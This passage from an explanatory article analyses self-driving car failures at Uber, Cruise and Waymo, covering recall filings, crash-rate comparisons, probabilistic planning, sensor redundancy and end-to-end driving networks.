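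The classifier's wrong labels came first, but the software did more harm by discarding the pedestrian's past movement. It could have predicted the path of even an object labelled "other" if it had kept the object's earlier positions. After the accident, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking can't prevent a collision.

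### San Francisco, 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove on and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise (2024) published an analysis of the accident by Exponent, an engineering consultancy it had hired.

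The car's software had tracked both the woman and the other driver's car, and their predicted paths indicated that they might collide. The planner checked whether either path would cross that of its own car but did not consider what would happen if the two collided. Exponent considers this a contributing factor, but says the car might have hit her even if it had reacted to the first collision. To avoid her, the car would have had to start braking 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in its lane. It started 0.25 seconds before impact, and Exponent thinks a human driver would probably have hit her too.

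The dragging had a different cause. After a collision, the software used the object's last tracked position to determine which part of the car had hit it. The lidar sensors detected only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software classified the collision as a side impact. This triggered a move to the outermost lane, whereas a frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop.

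The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so it set off again and reached 7.7 mph. It stopped only because one of its wheels was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction.

Unlike in Tempe, changes in the woman's label did not affect what the car did after the impact, because the collision software treated everything except vehicles as a person. The error was in the tracking, which put her in the wrong place. The design did not catch this error because the car needed only one estimate of where the impact had occurred to start moving again. A side camera showed the woman's legs the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and did not track them. Exponent says an alert human driver would have known that the car had hit something and investigated before driving on.

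### Assigning blame to a stage

Counting failures by stage could show whether recognition or planning fails more often, but the records are rarely detailed enough. For example, when Uber's test operators took over from the software, they could press one of two icons on a screen. One was for hazardous situations and the other was for odd but harmless behavior by the car, but neither recorded which stage had failed.

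Crash counts have the same weakness. Before the Tempe accident, Uber had recorded 37 crashes and incidents with its cars in autonomous mode. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, including 25 rear-end crashes. The software may still have contributed to the rear-end crashes, because a car that brakes for an imaginary obstacle is likely to be hit from behind.

Recall filings contain more detail about causes. Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, described problems involving school buses in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), floods in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), and construction zones in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). A fourth recall followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual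 traffic control*.

| Recall | Vehicles | What the car did | Likely stage at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Stopped or slowed for a school bus, then passed it too early | Prediction and planning |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Detected floodwater, but slowed instead of stopping | Planning |
| July 2026 | 3,871 | Drove at speed into freeway construction zones | Recognition, planning or both |
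| November 2026 | 4,488 | Moved off after something blocked its view of the officer | Tracking |

The school bus recall shows how hard it is to separate the stages. Waymo had changed how its software predicted other road users' behavior. As a result, the software sometimes classified the waiting car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and a rule to move out of the way overrode the rule to wait. The error came from prediction, but Waymo fixed it by changing the priorities in planning.

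The filing says that in the construction-zone incidents, the software prioritised avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. A study that sorted failures by stage would have to assign these 13 incidents to recognition or planning almost arbitrarily.

Investigators could instead replay an accident with one stage corrected, but this may not single out one stage as the cause either. In Tempe, a steady and correct label might have prevented the collision, but so might keeping the pedestrian's tracking history even when the labels were wrong. Four recalls by one company are too few to show which stage fails most often, but they show that better recognition alone would not have been enough, because the cars had detected the floodwater and had already stopped or slowed for the school buses.

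People can introduce errors too. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker a question about whether the bus had its signals on. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the worker answered "No", although the bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out. The car then drove past the bus.

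In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began investigating whether the school bus fix had worked. Most of the violations happened after Waymo installed the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

The same month, California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways after several drove into closed construction zones. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that the state called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped driving on freeways nationwide and issued another recall, but it was still working on a remedy.

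### Comparisons with human drivers

Waymo said in late 2025 that its cars had 80 percent fewer crashes with injuries and 91 percent fewer with serious injuries than human drivers, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. The company also claimed 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

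These are Waymo's own comparisons, and they depend on which human drivers and roads the company chose as the benchmark. NHTSA reported that Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025 and was adding about two million a week. That is enough to compare injuries but not deaths, since American drivers have only a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles.

A fleet can have a low crash rate and still fail repeatedly in particular situations. Crash rates measure average performance, and passing a school bus usually causes no crash; none of the incidents covered by the December 2025 recall caused one. Every Waymo car runs much the same software, so a mistake in one car is likely to recur in others. On May 18, 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area.

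### Planning for more than one possibility

A planner can guard against recognition errors if it receives probabilities instead of a single label. Suppose an object at the roadside has a 90 percent chance of being a plastic bag and a 10 percent chance of being a person about to step out. Hitting a person carries a penalty of 1,000. Braking hard carries a penalty of 5, because the car behind might crash into this one, and slowing gently carries a penalty of 1.

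| Action | Cost if it is a person | Cost if it is a bag | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 1,000 | 0 | 100 |
| Brake hard now | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Slow gently, look again, brake hard if it is a person | 6 | 1 | 1.5 |

A planner that receives only the label "bag" will drive on. If it receives the probabilities, it should slow down to give the sensors time for another look. The figures in the table are calculated as if the second look were always right. If it missed one person in 100, the expected loss from slowing would rise to about 2.5. If it missed one in 20, the expected loss would be about 6.5, and braking hard immediately would be better.

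This is called planning under partial observation. The planner keeps a probability for each possible state of the world and updates it with every new observation *o*. In the example,

P(person | *o*) = P(*o* | person) P(person) / [P(*o* | person) P(person) + P(*o* | bag) P(bag)].

Suppose people move towards the road half the time and bags only 5 percent of the time. If the object moves towards the road, the probability that it is a person rises from 10 to about 53 percent. A planner like this could have used the woman's movement in Tempe without settling on a label. After something blocked its view of the police officer, it could also have kept a high probability that the officer was still there.

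The same reasoning applies to people the car has not seen yet. According to the NTSB, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph near a school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026 braked but still hit a child, who had minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), into whether the car had been cautious enough. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car needs only about a third as much distance to brake from 10 mph as from 17 mph. But a car that slowed down wherever a child might be hidden would take much longer to complete its trips.

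Planning with uncertain recognition also takes more computation. If each of 20 objects could be one of three things, there are 3<sup>20</sup>, or about 3.5 billion, combinations. A planner has to skip most of them, and it may skip the one that matters, much as AlphaGo probably skipped Lee Sedol's move 78.

The probabilities also have to be well calibrated. With the figures above, braking hard is better than driving on whenever the chance of a person exceeds 0.5 percent. A classifier that gave every plastic bag a 1 percent chance of being a person would cause a lot of needless braking, which Uber's one-second delay was meant to prevent.

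Waymo's remedy for construction zones applies a simple version of this idea. The updated software slows the car when it detects that the car "may be" in a construction zone, without requiring certainty.

### Overlapping sensors and single networks

Different kinds of sensors can compensate for one another's errors. If two sensors each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will miss only one in a million. If the second sensor misses a tenth of the pedestrians that the first one misses, perhaps because the same parked van hides them from both, both will miss one in 10,000.

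Adding sensors also raises the cost, and sensors can interfere with each other, as the two radar systems in Uber's Volvo might have. Extra sensors help only if the car uses their data when deciding what to do. Uber's car had lidar, eight radars and 11 cameras, and a camera on Cruise's car showed the woman's legs.

A more radical remedy is end-to-end driving, in which one network turns camera images directly into steering and braking, or into a path for the car to follow. Engineers can train it to imitate human drivers. Training adjusts the whole network to reduce driving errors, so it doesn't have to reduce the images to labels such as "bicycle" or "other". If a faint sign that somebody is about to cross helps predict when a driver brakes, the network can use it.

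In its simplest form, an end-to-end driving network is a recognition system that outputs a steering angle. It may learn to look ahead internally, as Leela's network does in chess, but it doesn't have to compare alternative paths. It also depends heavily on its training data. A small steering error can take the car to a position that good drivers rarely get into, so the data has few examples of how to recover from it.

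Removing the stages also makes accidents harder to explain. The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe accident because Uber's software recorded each label and predicted path, and Uber could then change the rule that had discarded the woman's history. A single network has no such rule, so engineers can train it on more examples of people crossing the road, but they then have to test whether its driving has become worse elsewhere.

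Some developers therefore train the stages together but keep the intermediate outputs. These outputs show what the software detected, although they may not fully explain what the car did. Even a system divided into stages can be partly opaque. Cruise's car, for example, had a separate planner but used a deep network to predict how other road users would move.
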